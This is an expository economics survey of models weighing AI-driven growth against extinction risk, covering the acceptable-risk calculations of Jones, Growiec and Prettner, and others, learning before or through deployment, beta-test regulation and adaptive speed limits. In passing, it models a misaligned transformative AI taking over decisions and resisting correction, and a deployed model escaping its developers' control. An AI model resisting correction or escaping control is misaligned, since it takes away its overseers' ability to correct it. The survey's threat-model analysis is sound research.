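Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this kind of reasoning in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Players could contribute money to help their group avoid a catastrophe that would cost every member, and they could propose targets and make pledges before paying. Cooperation usually succeeded when players knew how much the group had to contribute, even if the size of the loss was uncertain. It collapsed when the required contribution was uncertain.

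Their follow-up, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), varied how uncertain the threshold was. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range of possible thresholds was narrow, but almost always failed when it was wide. Behavior changed sharply between the two, as the theory predicts. Research could therefore make an agreement possible if it narrows the range enough, but might change little otherwise.

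Unlike the players, governments can sometimes punish those who break a pledge. An agreement with penalties might hold even when the threshold is very uncertain, because the penalties would give a country a reason to limit its exposure whether or not it knew where the danger began.

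## AI-driven growth against the risk of extinction

A worse loss could weaken the case for self-protection, because survivors would have more need of the money spent on safety. This reason doesn't apply to extinction, which leaves no survivors.

### The condition for preventing extinction

Let death have a utility of zero. A society that spends e on safety, consumes c, and dies out with probability p(e) maximizes (1 − p(e)) u(c). At the best level of spending,

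−p'(e) × u(c)/u'(c) = 1 − p(e).

The right side is the chance that society survives to bear the cost of the last unit it spent. On the left, u(c)/u'(c) is the value of being alive, measured in consumption. Dividing this value by the chance of survival gives the value of a statistical life. Prudence drops out because only survivors bear the cost, and they are all equally well off.

Suppose consumption is 100 units and being alive is worth 600. With a 10 percent chance of extinction, spending one more unit is worthwhile if it cuts that chance by at least 0.15 percentage points. In the earlier example with logarithmic utility, where the loss left the victim with 1 unit out of 100, spending one more unit was worthwhile only if it cut the chance of the loss by at least 2.4 points.

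The condition depends on the level of utility as well as its curvature. Adding a constant to u made no difference in the earlier models, but here it determines how much better life is than death. With relative risk aversion (γ) above 1, the usual function c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is negative, which would make death preferable to life. Economists therefore add a constant, ū, and choose it to match what people pay to reduce their risk of dying. γ then has no effect on whether the next small safety measure is worthwhile, but it does matter when consumption changes a lot, as it might with advanced AI.

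### How long to run a dangerous technology

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024), Jones asked how much extinction risk society should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. He chose both figures for illustration.

Let v(c) be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, which is u(c)/(c × u'(c)). In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. With g for the growth rate and h for the annual chance of extinction, society should keep using the AI as long as

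h × v(c) ≤ g.

At the start, another year brings a gain of 0.10 years of consumption and an expected loss of 1 percent of 6, or 0.06. As people get richer, v rises because their lives become more valuable relative to their consumption, and they should stop when it reaches 10. If c is consumption relative to today's, v is 6 + ln c when γ is 1, so consumption has to rise 55-fold before they stop. When γ is 2, v is 7c − 1, and consumption has to rise by only 57 percent.

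| γ | Years of AI use | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No limit | No limit | Approaches 100% |
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The first row follows from Jones's formula, though he did not calculate it. When γ is 0.5, v falls as consumption rises, so the planner never has a reason to stop.

The answer is just as sensitive to the size of the risk. If the annual chance of extinction is 2 percent instead of 1, the AI is too dangerous once v exceeds 5. Since v is already 6, planners with a γ of 1, 2 or 3 should all stop immediately. Poorer people might disagree, because with a γ of 2, someone who consumes half the average has a v of 2.5 and would accept the 2 percent risk for about five years.

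### Why bounded utility limits the acceptable risk

In Jones's second model, society takes the whole extinction risk at the moment it adopts AI. Consumption then grows by 10 percent a year instead of 2. The highest acceptable risk is

1 − (welfare without AI)/(welfare with AI if humanity survives).

Jones also considered a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite immediately, and an AI that halves the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year. His discount factor (β), which excludes mortality but includes an adjustment for births, is about 0.99. The table shows the highest acceptable risk in each case. Jones did not include γ = 0.5, so that row again comes from applying his formula.

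| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Singularity | Singularity, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Any below 100% | Any below 100% | Any below 100% | Any below 100% |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a γ of 2, annual utility is 7 − 1/c, which equals 6 at today's consumption and would reach 7 at infinite consumption. Even a singularity can therefore raise annual utility by at most a sixth, so a planner who expected no growth without one would accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. If consumption would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year, much of the same gain would eventually come without a singularity, and the maximum acceptable risk falls to 7.1 percent.

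Logarithmic utility has no upper limit. Each doubling of consumption adds 0.69 to annual utility, however rich people already are, so enough growth can outweigh almost any chance of extinction. Jones found it unappealing that a planner with a γ of 1 or less, lower than most economists assume, would accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite consumption.

### Longer lives

A lower death rate raises the acceptable risk of extinction because it adds years of life, and extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption does. With a γ of 2, halving the death rate would justify an extinction risk of about 26 percent even if growth stayed at 2 percent. In this model, the prospect of curing diseases is therefore a much stronger reason to accept danger than the prospect of wealth.

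The result assumes a planner who adds up everyone's utility. Life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years, and the population also grows faster because the birth rate stays the same. Jones gives a simpler example in which a fixed number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespan doubles the population, and a planner who does not discount the future would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction to achieve it. Someone who cares about humanity's survival, and not just the number of years people live, would reject that trade.

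Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. When Jones reduced discounting, the acceptable risk for a singularity with a γ of 2 fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI did not lengthen lives. If AI halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose from 30 to 91 percent, because all future generations would live longer too.

### What the growth model leaves out

Jones acknowledges that his model omits safety spending and the option of delaying AI until it is less dangerous. The model also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 percent of the population, although many people consider extinction worse.

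The model also omits learning, so it cannot show whether incomplete knowledge justifies early restraint. The planner knows the risk, or at least its average, and never receives new information about it. In the first model, surviving a year of AI use does not change the estimated danger of the following year.

This omission can reverse the recommendation. Suppose the risk of extinction from adopting AI is equally likely to be zero or 8 percent. With a γ of 2 and 10 percent growth, the average risk of 4 percent is below the cut-off of 4.9 percent, so Jones's planner adopts the AI. But if a study could determine the true risk without deploying the AI, the planner should wait for the result, even if it took up to about 25 years. Waiting delays a limited gain in consumption, but it lets the planner reject the AI if the risk turns out to be 8 percent. Tom Houlden (2024) extended the model to allow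 pauses, and in his corrected code a pause is optimal for some parameter values.

The model is also optimistic in giving the average consumer the full gain from growth. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) separates households from the owners of AI, and lets households veto AI development if they accept permanently lower consumption. It finds that households will use the veto if their γ is above a threshold, even when the winners gain enough to compensate them. The households are protecting themselves against displacement, which no market insures. A high γ can therefore justify opposition to AI for reasons unrelated to extinction.

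Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, objects that counting only consumption, utility or survival leaves out much of what makes a life good, such as agency and relationships. This omission matters most when people survive but lose control of their future.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, took AI development as given and asked how much of GDP should go towards making it safer. The possible extinction comes at the end of a period of T years. Society spends x on safety before then, and chooses the amount so that

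u'(c) = −p'(x) × β × V,

where V is the utility of the rest of people's lives. This is a two-period version of the extinction condition.

His benchmark assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The benchmark values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, sets γ to 2, and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

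Changing one assumption at a time moves recommended spending between 5.9 and 29.5 percent of GDP. The lowest figure applies if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and the highest if society also values one future generation as large as the present one. Halving either the value of a life or the risk cuts spending to 8.3 percent. When Jones drew the main parameters at random 10 million times, recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the draws, mostly those in which the risk was small and money did little to reduce it.

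These figures seem too high by Jones's own standard. In the benchmark case, ten years of spending costs almost 1.6 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It reduces the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 draft appears to count the effect of ten years' spending but only one year's cost.

Counting the full cost has the same effect as making the risk ten times smaller. The recommendation of 15.8 percent of GDP then applies to a 10 percent risk, and 8.3 percent to a 5 percent risk. At the benchmark risk of 1 percent, the recommended spending is zero. The results from the random draws have the same problem.

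Large spending may still be justified. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. The result for a 1 percent risk also depends on the assumption that safety is very expensive. Under his other benchmark assumptions, spending an extra 1 percent of one year's GDP is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 12,000. Nobody has good evidence on whether safety research can do that.

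### Scenarios of doom and growth

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break the probability of an AI catastrophe into four steps. Transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability p₁. It takes over the main decisions with probability p₂, and its goals are misaligned with human welfare with probability p₃. If its goals start out well aligned, there is still a probability p₄ that it will resist correction when circumstances change. The chance of doom is

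p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are one half, the result is about 19 percent. Public estimates of the chance of doom range from below 0.01 percent to above 95 percent, and the formula can match any of them. The formula does help separate scenarios with the same chance of doom but different benefits. In the model, very fast growth requires an AI takeover because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back, so society cannot get the largest gains while keeping control.

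In the main case, growth rises from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, β is about 0.97 and γ is 1.5. The planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. (One passage in the paper mistakenly gives 0.0028 percent.) The planner accepts certain extinction only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover. If the danger keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner refuses the AI altogether.

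These limits are much stricter than Jones's, mainly because Growiec and Prettner set the zero point of utility at an extremely low level of consumption. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death. For an American, that amount would be roughly a dollar a year. The table shows the value of a year of life that this implies, and how the limits change if that value is instead 6 years of consumption, as in Jones's model.

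| γ | Accepted risk in the paper | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Accepted risk if that value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with a realistic γ would avoid transformative AI unless it was almost completely safe, but that conclusion depends more on their zero point than on γ. Valuing one more year of life at 430 years of consumption is unrealistic. With a more realistic value, the planner in the main case would accept a risk of about 16 percent.

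They also calculate what society would pay to avoid extinction. With logarithmic utility and 30 percent growth, it would give up 87.5 percent of its consumption every year to eliminate a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. This is less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because consumption would return to its original level within seven years. A sensible budget would depend on how much safety the money buys, as well as on willingness to pay.

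Growiec and Prettner claim that society would pay at least 10 percent of consumption even under AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low estimate of extinction risk. But their calculation assumes a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction, plus a similar chance of later extinction. They attribute to LeCun an overall estimate below 0.01 percent, which is less than a hundredth of the immediate risk alone.

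### Does a higher risk weaken the incentive to prevent it?

In a second paper, *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner argue that acknowledging extinction risk makes people less willing to prevent it. An annual chance of extinction, M, lowers the weight on later payoffs just as discounting does. People's own mortality also makes them value the future less, but caring about their children partly offsets this. Extinction would kill the children too, so a higher M makes everyone more impatient, and impatient people invest less in preventing distant harm.

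The argument works for a planner who takes the risk as given. In the earlier discounting example, a 1 percent annual chance of extinction would cut the present value of preventing a 100-unit loss in fifty years from 22 to 13. In the p(doom) paper, a constant hazard from other causes adds to the discount rate. When that rate rises from 3 to 5 percent, the share of consumption society would give up to avoid extinction in 100 years falls from 92 to 27 percent. The share it would give up to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction falls only from 87 to 81 percent.

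The calculation is different for a planner who can change M, because lowering the hazard also raises the value of everything that follows. The table shows what three permanent reductions in the hazard are worth, assuming a year of life is worth 1 unit of utility and β is 0.97.

| Annual chance of extinction | Eliminating it | Halving it | Cutting it by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
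| 1% | 8.1 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 20.6 | 5.7 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 25.5 | 4.9 | 0.1 |

Eliminating the hazard is always worth more when the hazard is higher. Halving it is also worth more as the hazard rises, but only up to a point, because halving a hazard of 10 percent a year still leaves humanity little time to enjoy the benefit. The paradox applies most clearly to a small, fixed reduction, which is worth less when the remaining hazard is greater.

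When money can reduce a single danger, the incentive to spend grows with the risk. In Jones's spending model, doubling the initial risk raises recommended spending from 15.8 to 23.2 percent of GDP, and it would still rise if the units were corrected. Other existential risks enter his model only through β. Growiec and Prettner think these background risks are far smaller than the risk from AI.

Growiec and Prettner allow an exception when people believe an intervention will lower the extinction risk. But that exception covers any safety policy a planner would seriously consider, so the subtitle of their paper, "Acknowledging Extinction Risk Reduces the Incentive to Prevent It", is too broad. Their argument fits private citizens better, since none of them can noticeably change the risk alone.

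Competing developers may have little incentive to hold back even if they are patient. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two developers racing for a prize that goes only to the winner, where a catastrophe caused by either would hurt both. Each expects the same loss whether it or its rival deploys first, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect its decision to race. A social planner would still count the loss and deploy later.

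## Learning about AI's harms before or through deployment

Jones's planner never learns more about how dangerous AI is. Several economists have since added learning to the problem, and their advice depends largely on where the information comes from. In *lab learning*, it comes with time or from testing, regardless of how much the technology is used, while in *learning by doing* it comes only from deployment.

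### A faster technology that may bring a disaster

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can replace an old technology with a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous, in which case a disaster will strike at a random date and every sector using the technology will then suffer damage each year. Some of those sectors can switch back to the old technology, but others cannot.

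Let p be the current probability that the technology is dangerous, and h the annual hazard rate of the disaster if the technology is dangerous. Each year without a disaster lowers p by about h × p × (1 − p). This is lab learning, because p falls by the same amount whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption for simplicity, but they also think people can recognize many misuses of a technology before it is widespread.

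Let Y_O and Y_N be a sector's annual output with the old and new technologies, which grow at rates g_O and g_N. The damage is d × Y_N a year, η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and r is the annual discount rate. If the damage is at least as large as the new technology's output, the planner should use the new technology in that sector when

Y_N − Y_O > p × h × η × [Y_O/(r − g_O) + (d − 1)Y_N/(r − g_N)].

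The left side is the output gained this year. The right side is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and leaves the sector stuck with the new technology, multiplied by the resulting loss. That loss is the output the old technology would have produced, plus the amount by which future damage exceeds the new technology's output.

In the paper's numerical example, the old and new technologies start out equally productive. The old one grows by 2 percent a year and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 percent. The new one has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and if it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using it would be stuck with it. Damage ranges from one to five times output, and the discount rate is 4 percent (a discount factor β of about 0.96).

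Acemoglu and Lensman report that full adoption should take about 40 years with the slower-growing technology and almost 60 with the faster one (their formula gives 43 and 59). The table shows the share of sectors that should have adopted the technology if no disaster has happened yet.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that the technology is dangerous | Adoption, 2.6% growth | Adoption, 3.8% growth |
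|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

### Why faster growth can slow adoption

The faster technology should start to spread after about 9 years instead of 18, because it soon outperforms the old one. But it falls behind after about 22 years.

In this example, a sector is in year 30, the damage would be twice the new technology's output, and the old technology's output is counted as 1. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, adopting it adds 0.20 to this year's output against an expected loss of 0.18, so the sector should adopt. If it grows by 3.8 percent, the gain is 0.72 but the expected loss is 1.20. The loss rises more than the gain because the damage is permanent and grows as fast as the technology. At a 4 percent discount rate, the present value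 of a permanent loss is about 71 times its current annual size if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8 percent.

That second figure is so high because 3.8 percent is almost equal to the discount rate. If the discount rate were 5 percent, full adoption would take about 36 years with the slower technology and 32 with the faster one, so the ranking would reverse. The result also depends on the damage being large. Acemoglu and Lensman show that faster growth speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output.

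### Where the caution comes from

As in Arrow and Fisher's model, the planner is risk-neutral, so the caution comes entirely from irreversibility, not prudence. If every sector could switch back after a disaster, η would be zero, and the planner would adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive, however likely the disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman call the planner's caution a "precautionary motive", but it is unrelated to the precautionary effect in the toxic-good model, which depends on how P compares with A.

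The adoption rule depends only on the planner's current belief about the danger, not on what the planner expects to learn, although the paper describes the delay as a way to wait and learn. A planner who knew that the hazard was 1 percent a year and expected no further information would make the same choice today as one who saw a 20 percent chance of a 5 percent hazard. Expected learning doesn't affect the choice because a sector can freely give up the technology at any time before the disaster. Unless the disaster strikes this year, using the technology now doesn't limit what the planner can do with next year's information.

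In this model, learning ends the early restraint but does not cause it. If the estimated hazard stayed at 1 percent a year, 30 percent of sectors would never adopt the slower technology and 90 percent would never adopt the faster one.

Private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. For example, AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. In the paper's illustration, where a firm's own damage is the square root of society's, unregulated firms would reach full adoption in about 30 and 40 years instead of 43 and 59. Taxing each sector separately could correct this but would require detailed information about the damage in each. A simpler rule would bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let firms in other sectors decide for themselves.

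### When only deployment reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might produce information. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that this can reverse the advice to delay.

Gans's 2024 draft models a risk-neutral planner over two periods. AI brings a benefit b in each period. With probability p it is harmful and also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner chooses what share x of society adopts AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period is also x. If no harm appears, the probability that AI is harmful falls to p(1 − x)/(1 − px).

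Suppose first that society can give up AI in the second period. If everyone adopts it now, the planner will know for certain whether it is harmful and will keep it only if it is safe. The expected payoff is

b − pd + β(1 − p)b,

which is positive if

p < (1 + β)b/(d + βb).

With b = 1, d = 4 and β = 0.9, full adoption is worthwhile up to a 39 percent chance of harm. If the planner expected to learn nothing, the limit would be b/d, or 25 percent. At a 30 percent chance of harm, adopting AI has an expected net loss of 0.2 in the first period. But the 70 percent chance of learning that it is safe adds 0.63 after discounting, for an expected net gain of 0.43.

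The 2024 draft prints the denominator as d − βb, although its payoff formula gives a plus sign. The misprint would raise the limit to 61 percent, even though full adoption has an expected loss of 0.55 at a 50 percent chance of harm.

Gans compares first-period adoption with what the planner would choose if learning were impossible. In his table, an optimist is a planner who would adopt AI without further information, because p is below b/d, and a pessimist is one who would not.

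| | Society can give up AI | Society cannot give up AI |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Adopt more | Optimist adopts less, pessimist adopts more |
| Lab learning | No change | Optimist adopts less, pessimist doesn't change |

"Adopt more" describes an incentive, which doesn't always change how much someone adopts. An optimist who can give up AI later already adopts it fully, so only a pessimist's choice can change. A pessimist who is nearly sure that AI is harmful still refuses it, because good news is too unlikely to justify the experiment.

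The next table applies the model to the same numbers, with the assumption that the lab study always gives the right answer. It shows the highest chance of harm at which any adoption today is worthwhile.

| | Nothing learned | Lab study | Learning by doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society can give up AI | 25% | 25% | 39% |
| Society cannot give up AI | 25% | 15% | 29% |

In the last cell, full adoption is best only below 15 percent. Between 15 and 29 percent, the planner should let part of society adopt AI and wait for the result. An optimist who sees a 20 percent chance of harm would limit first-period adoption to 69 percent of society, whereas a pessimist who sees a 27 percent chance would raise it from zero to 45 percent. (The draft puts the upper limit at 33 percent, but it fails to compare partial adoption with no adoption at all. At a 30 percent chance of harm, the best partial adoption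 still loses about 0.07.)

When an optimistic planner cannot undo AI adoption, real-world learning justifies a smaller first step, as lab learning does. The summary on Economic Policy's website, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, therefore goes too far in claiming that real-world learning turns the precautionary argument "on its head".

### What a laboratory can find out

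Gans thinks learning in the lab works best when a product behaves in use as it did in testing. Regulators assume this for medicines and building materials. But lab tests may miss harms that depend on how people respond to a product. A new social media algorithm could look harmless in a short trial and still change how people behave once everyone uses it. Generative AI might discourage students by making assessment harder, but it could also give them new ways to learn, and a short study might not show which effect is larger.

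Regulators also need to be able to act on what they learn. Gans warns that by the time a harm becomes clear, developers may have taken one AI architecture so far that switching to a safer one is no longer practical. He therefore recommends public funding for alternatives that the market neglects. He also recommends investing in ways to limit harm once it appears, such as better cybersecurity. When learning requires deployment and society can give up AI, investing in limiting harm weakens the case for adopting AI in order to learn, because the information would prevent less damage.

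### If the first harm is terminal

In the reversible version of Gans's model, the whole advantage of learning by doing comes from being able to withdraw AI if it proves harmful. Withdrawal avoids a second-period net loss of d − b, so the option to withdraw has an expected value of βp(d − b), or 0.81 in the example with a 30 percent chance of harm.

Now suppose that the first harm is permanent, so withdrawing AI can't stop it. The payoff from full adoption loses the 0.81 and falls from 0.43 to −0.38. The highest acceptable chance of harm drops from 39 percent back to 25 percent, the same as when the planner learns nothing. Learning that AI is safe wouldn't help, because a planner who had adopted it would have kept it anyway.

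Those figures assume damage of 4 in each period. If the first harm were instead extinction, a loss of 100 times one period's benefit, adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below 1.9 percent. If a lab study could also settle the question before the second period, the planner should adopt AI immediately only if that chance were below about 1 percent. In this case, the prospect of learning in the lab justifies delay even if society could otherwise give up AI at any time.

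Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which societies can survive and respond to. His argument could extend to catastrophic risks if smaller accidents of the same kind came first and developers recognized them as warnings. Harmless deployments are weaker evidence about catastrophic risks, because they would also occur if the danger appeared only above some level of capability.

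### Testing on a limited number of users

In Gans's model, society learns for certain only if everyone adopts AI. But a small trial may be enough, as in the earlier release example. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study how large such a trial should be. Their examples are beta tests, in which a developer gives a product to a limited group of users before deciding on a wider release.

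Let N be the population and κ the number of testers needed to get information for certain. With fewer testers, say m, the chance of getting information is (m/κ)^α, where α is below 1. The first few testers therefore add the most to this chance. The regulator compares the value of the information with the expected harm of the test:

Λ = β × (expected gain per person from deciding after the test) / (expected net loss per tester now).

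The second period represents the long run, so β can be above 1 in this model. If full release would do more harm than good on current evidence, the best test size is

m = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)),

or κ if that is smaller.

In the reversible example, with a 30 percent chance of harm and β = 0.9, a trial on a tenth of the population that always revealed the truth would cut the first-period loss from 0.2 to 0.02 and raise the total payoff from 0.43 to 0.61. There would then be no reason to release AI to everyone for the sake of learning. If the damage were ten times larger and α were one half, the best trial would cover only 0.8 percent of the population and have a 29 percent chance of producing information.

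Guerreiro and colleagues also ask whether taxes could lead developers to run the right test. A tax equal to the actual damage works if developers and society agree about the risks. But suppose a product brings a benefit of 1, the possible damage is 4, and society puts the chance of harm at 30 percent while the developer puts it at 5 percent. Society expects the tax to be 1.2, which is more than the benefit, but the developer expects it to be only 0.2 and releases the product. Regulators could adjust the tax if they knew what the developer believed, but a developer could lower its bill by pretending to be more worried than it was.

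They therefore propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first allows full release or sets a maximum number of testers. After seeing the test results, it approves the product or orders the developer to withdraw it. In the model, this rule achieves the best outcome for society, as judged by the regulator's beliefs, even if the regulator does not know the developer's beliefs. It also works when a developer cannot pay for large damages. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of this kind of testing.

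The rule is limited by its model's assumption that the harm from a test is proportional to the number of testers. Even a small trial can still be a large risk if one user, or the system itself, could cause a catastrophe.

Second, the model gives the second period no weight when release is irreversible, so the regulator allows any release with a positive expected value. This removes all the value of learning. In the example where a tenth of the population is enough for a test, the trial would be worth about 0.53 even if the testers could never give up AI, but the rule for irreversible release would forbid it.

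### Adaptive speed limits

Most technologies produce information both through use and through the passage of time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both. In their model, a firm can raise but never lower the level of a technology, which can represent how widely the firm deploys it or how far the firm develops it. Raising the level reveals something about the danger but commits society to the higher level. Waiting also reveals something about the danger but postpones the benefits. The two kinds of evidence can interact, as when a side effect becomes visible only after many people have used a product for several years.

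The regulator knows no more than the firm and does not know how the firm learns. Using only public information, it works out how fast it would expand the technology if it ran the project itself. It then makes that pace the legal maximum, an adaptive speed limit that changes as new public evidence arrives.

In Gans's irreversible case, for example, the regulator would cap first-period adoption at 69 percent of society if the chance of harm were 20 percent. In the second period, it would lift the cap if no harm had appeared and allow no further expansion if harm had.

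Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems:

- **Theorem 1.** The adaptive speed limit gives society the best possible guarantee, whatever the firm learns and whatever its preferences, within the limits the model sets. On average, society does at least as well as if the regulator ran the technology itself.
- **Theorem 2.** If the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that offers this guarantee and that the regulator never has reason to abandon later.

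No policy can have a stronger guarantee than the one in the first theorem, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator does not, and then the regulator could not improve on its own plan.

The harder part of the proof shows that the firm's freedom to go slower never makes society worse off on average. This assumes that the firm is more willing to take risks than society is. Suppose a technology gives society and the firm a payoff of 1 each if it is safe, but −3 to society and −1 to the firm if it is harmful. The firm would expand it until the chance of harm reached 50 percent, while society would want to stop at 25 percent. So if the firm holds back, it must either have learned something bad enough to worry society too or expect to learn something worth waiting for.

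The second theorem rules out taxes and subsidies that give the same guarantee but reward the firm for moving up to the limit. The regulator would later want to remove that reward, because a firm that got bad news would stop sooner without it. The speed limit offers no reward, so it doesn't depend on the regulator's ability to commit to a policy.

### What the guarantee does not cover

The guarantee is about averages, so society can follow the best speed limit and still suffer a disaster. It also depends on the quality of the regulator's own plan. If the regulator greatly underestimates the danger, the limit will be too high, and the theorem does not show that the firm will stop in time.

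The guarantee also does not apply to a firm that is more cautious than society. If a safe technology brought society a benefit of 1 but the firm only 0.2, and a harmful one brought each of them a loss of 3, the firm would stop once the chance of harm exceeded about 6 percent, while society would want to continue up to 25 percent. A speed limit cannot correct this because it cannot make the firm go faster.

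The model has one firm and one regulator, so it leaves out the race between developers that Tan models. The regulator must be able to observe the level of the technology and punish any breach severely enough that the firm never exceeds the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to monitor and enforce them.

In the model, society can also respond to bad news by going no further. This works when the harm from the level already reached is bearable, or when warnings come before the dangerous level. If one more step could cause extinction, the regulator would have to account for that possibility from the start, because extinction would leave no later decision that the evidence could improve.

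## Delaying AI to gain time for safety research

In the models of learning, a regulator delays AI to find out whether it is dangerous. But developers can also use the time to make AI less dangerous, which is a reason to wait even if nobody expects to learn more about the risk.

Suppose that launching an advanced AI today would carry a 20 percent chance of human extinction, and that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction each year until a successful launch ends them. These figures are certain, so studying the risks further could not improve the decision. Humanity still has the best chance of survival if it waits about 29 years, when the risk of launching will have fallen to just under 1 percent.

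In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the same two dangers, an unsafe launch and the other dangers faced while waiting. The best time to launch is when another year of research would raise the chance of a safe launch by the same proportion as the other dangers would lower the chance of reaching the launch at all. If research did not make the launch safer, waiting would only add exposure to those other dangers.

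### State and step hazard

Existing AI systems may be dangerous too. The risk that a deployed model escapes its developers' control is a state hazard, meaning that it adds up month by month. Each increase in capability brings a step hazard, because nobody yet knows how the stronger model will behave. The distinction between state and step hazards comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and some later authors call step hazard "transition risk".

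Without any safety research, the cumulative hazard of an advance in capability is

Σ (months spent at each level × state hazard per month) + Σ (step hazard of each increase).

Slowing AI development adds months but doesn't change the number of steps, so it adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. A complete pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but developers still have to take the same steps afterward.

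Suppose capability rises steadily to a new level. State hazard is 0.2 percent a month, and the steps up to that level add a total risk of 5 percent, however long they take. The table shows the chance of catastrophe if the advance takes ten or twenty months.

| Share of later hazard that research removes each month | Ten months | Twenty months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.6% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
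| 10% | 4.2% | 3.7% |

Going slower pays only in the last row, where the research is productive enough to outweigh ten more months of state hazard.

### When faster growth lowers total risk

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use this accounting to argue that faster growth usually makes long-run survival more likely. In their basic model, all the danger is state hazard and depends on the level of technology. Humanity can survive in the long run only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero, in which case faster growth shortens the time spent at dangerous levels of technology. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any rate of growth. Permanent stagnation also makes catastrophe certain, because even a small hazard adds up without limit if it never falls.

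They expect the hazard to fall eventually because richer societies buy more safety, as in Jones's model, where life becomes more valuable relative to consumption. The hazard first rises with technology and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. It falls fast enough for long-run survival only if relative risk aversion (γ) is above 1. When γ is above 1, the value of the future approaches an upper limit as consumption grows, while giving up 1 percent of consumption reduces utility by less and less. In the toxic-good model, by contrast, the prospect of learning justifies restraint only when γ is below 1.

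The gain from faster growth may be small. In their simulation, γ is 1.5, the economy grows by 2 percent a year, and today's hazard is 0.1 percent a year. Humanity's chance of long-run survival is then about 65 percent, and jumping ahead by ten years of growth raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

The argument also assumes that all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve over time regardless of how fast other technology grows. The hazard is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is time. Humanity may survive if technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, but catastrophe is certain if it grows like (1 + t)^1.5. This is closer to the argument for delaying AI, where capability might advance faster than safety research. In the forum thread *Existential risk and economic growth*, a commenter on Aschenbrenner's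 earlier draft cited two related arguments, Wei Dai's that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and Eliezer Yudkowsky's that more people can usefully work in parallel on unsafe AI. If either is right, slower growth would be safer.

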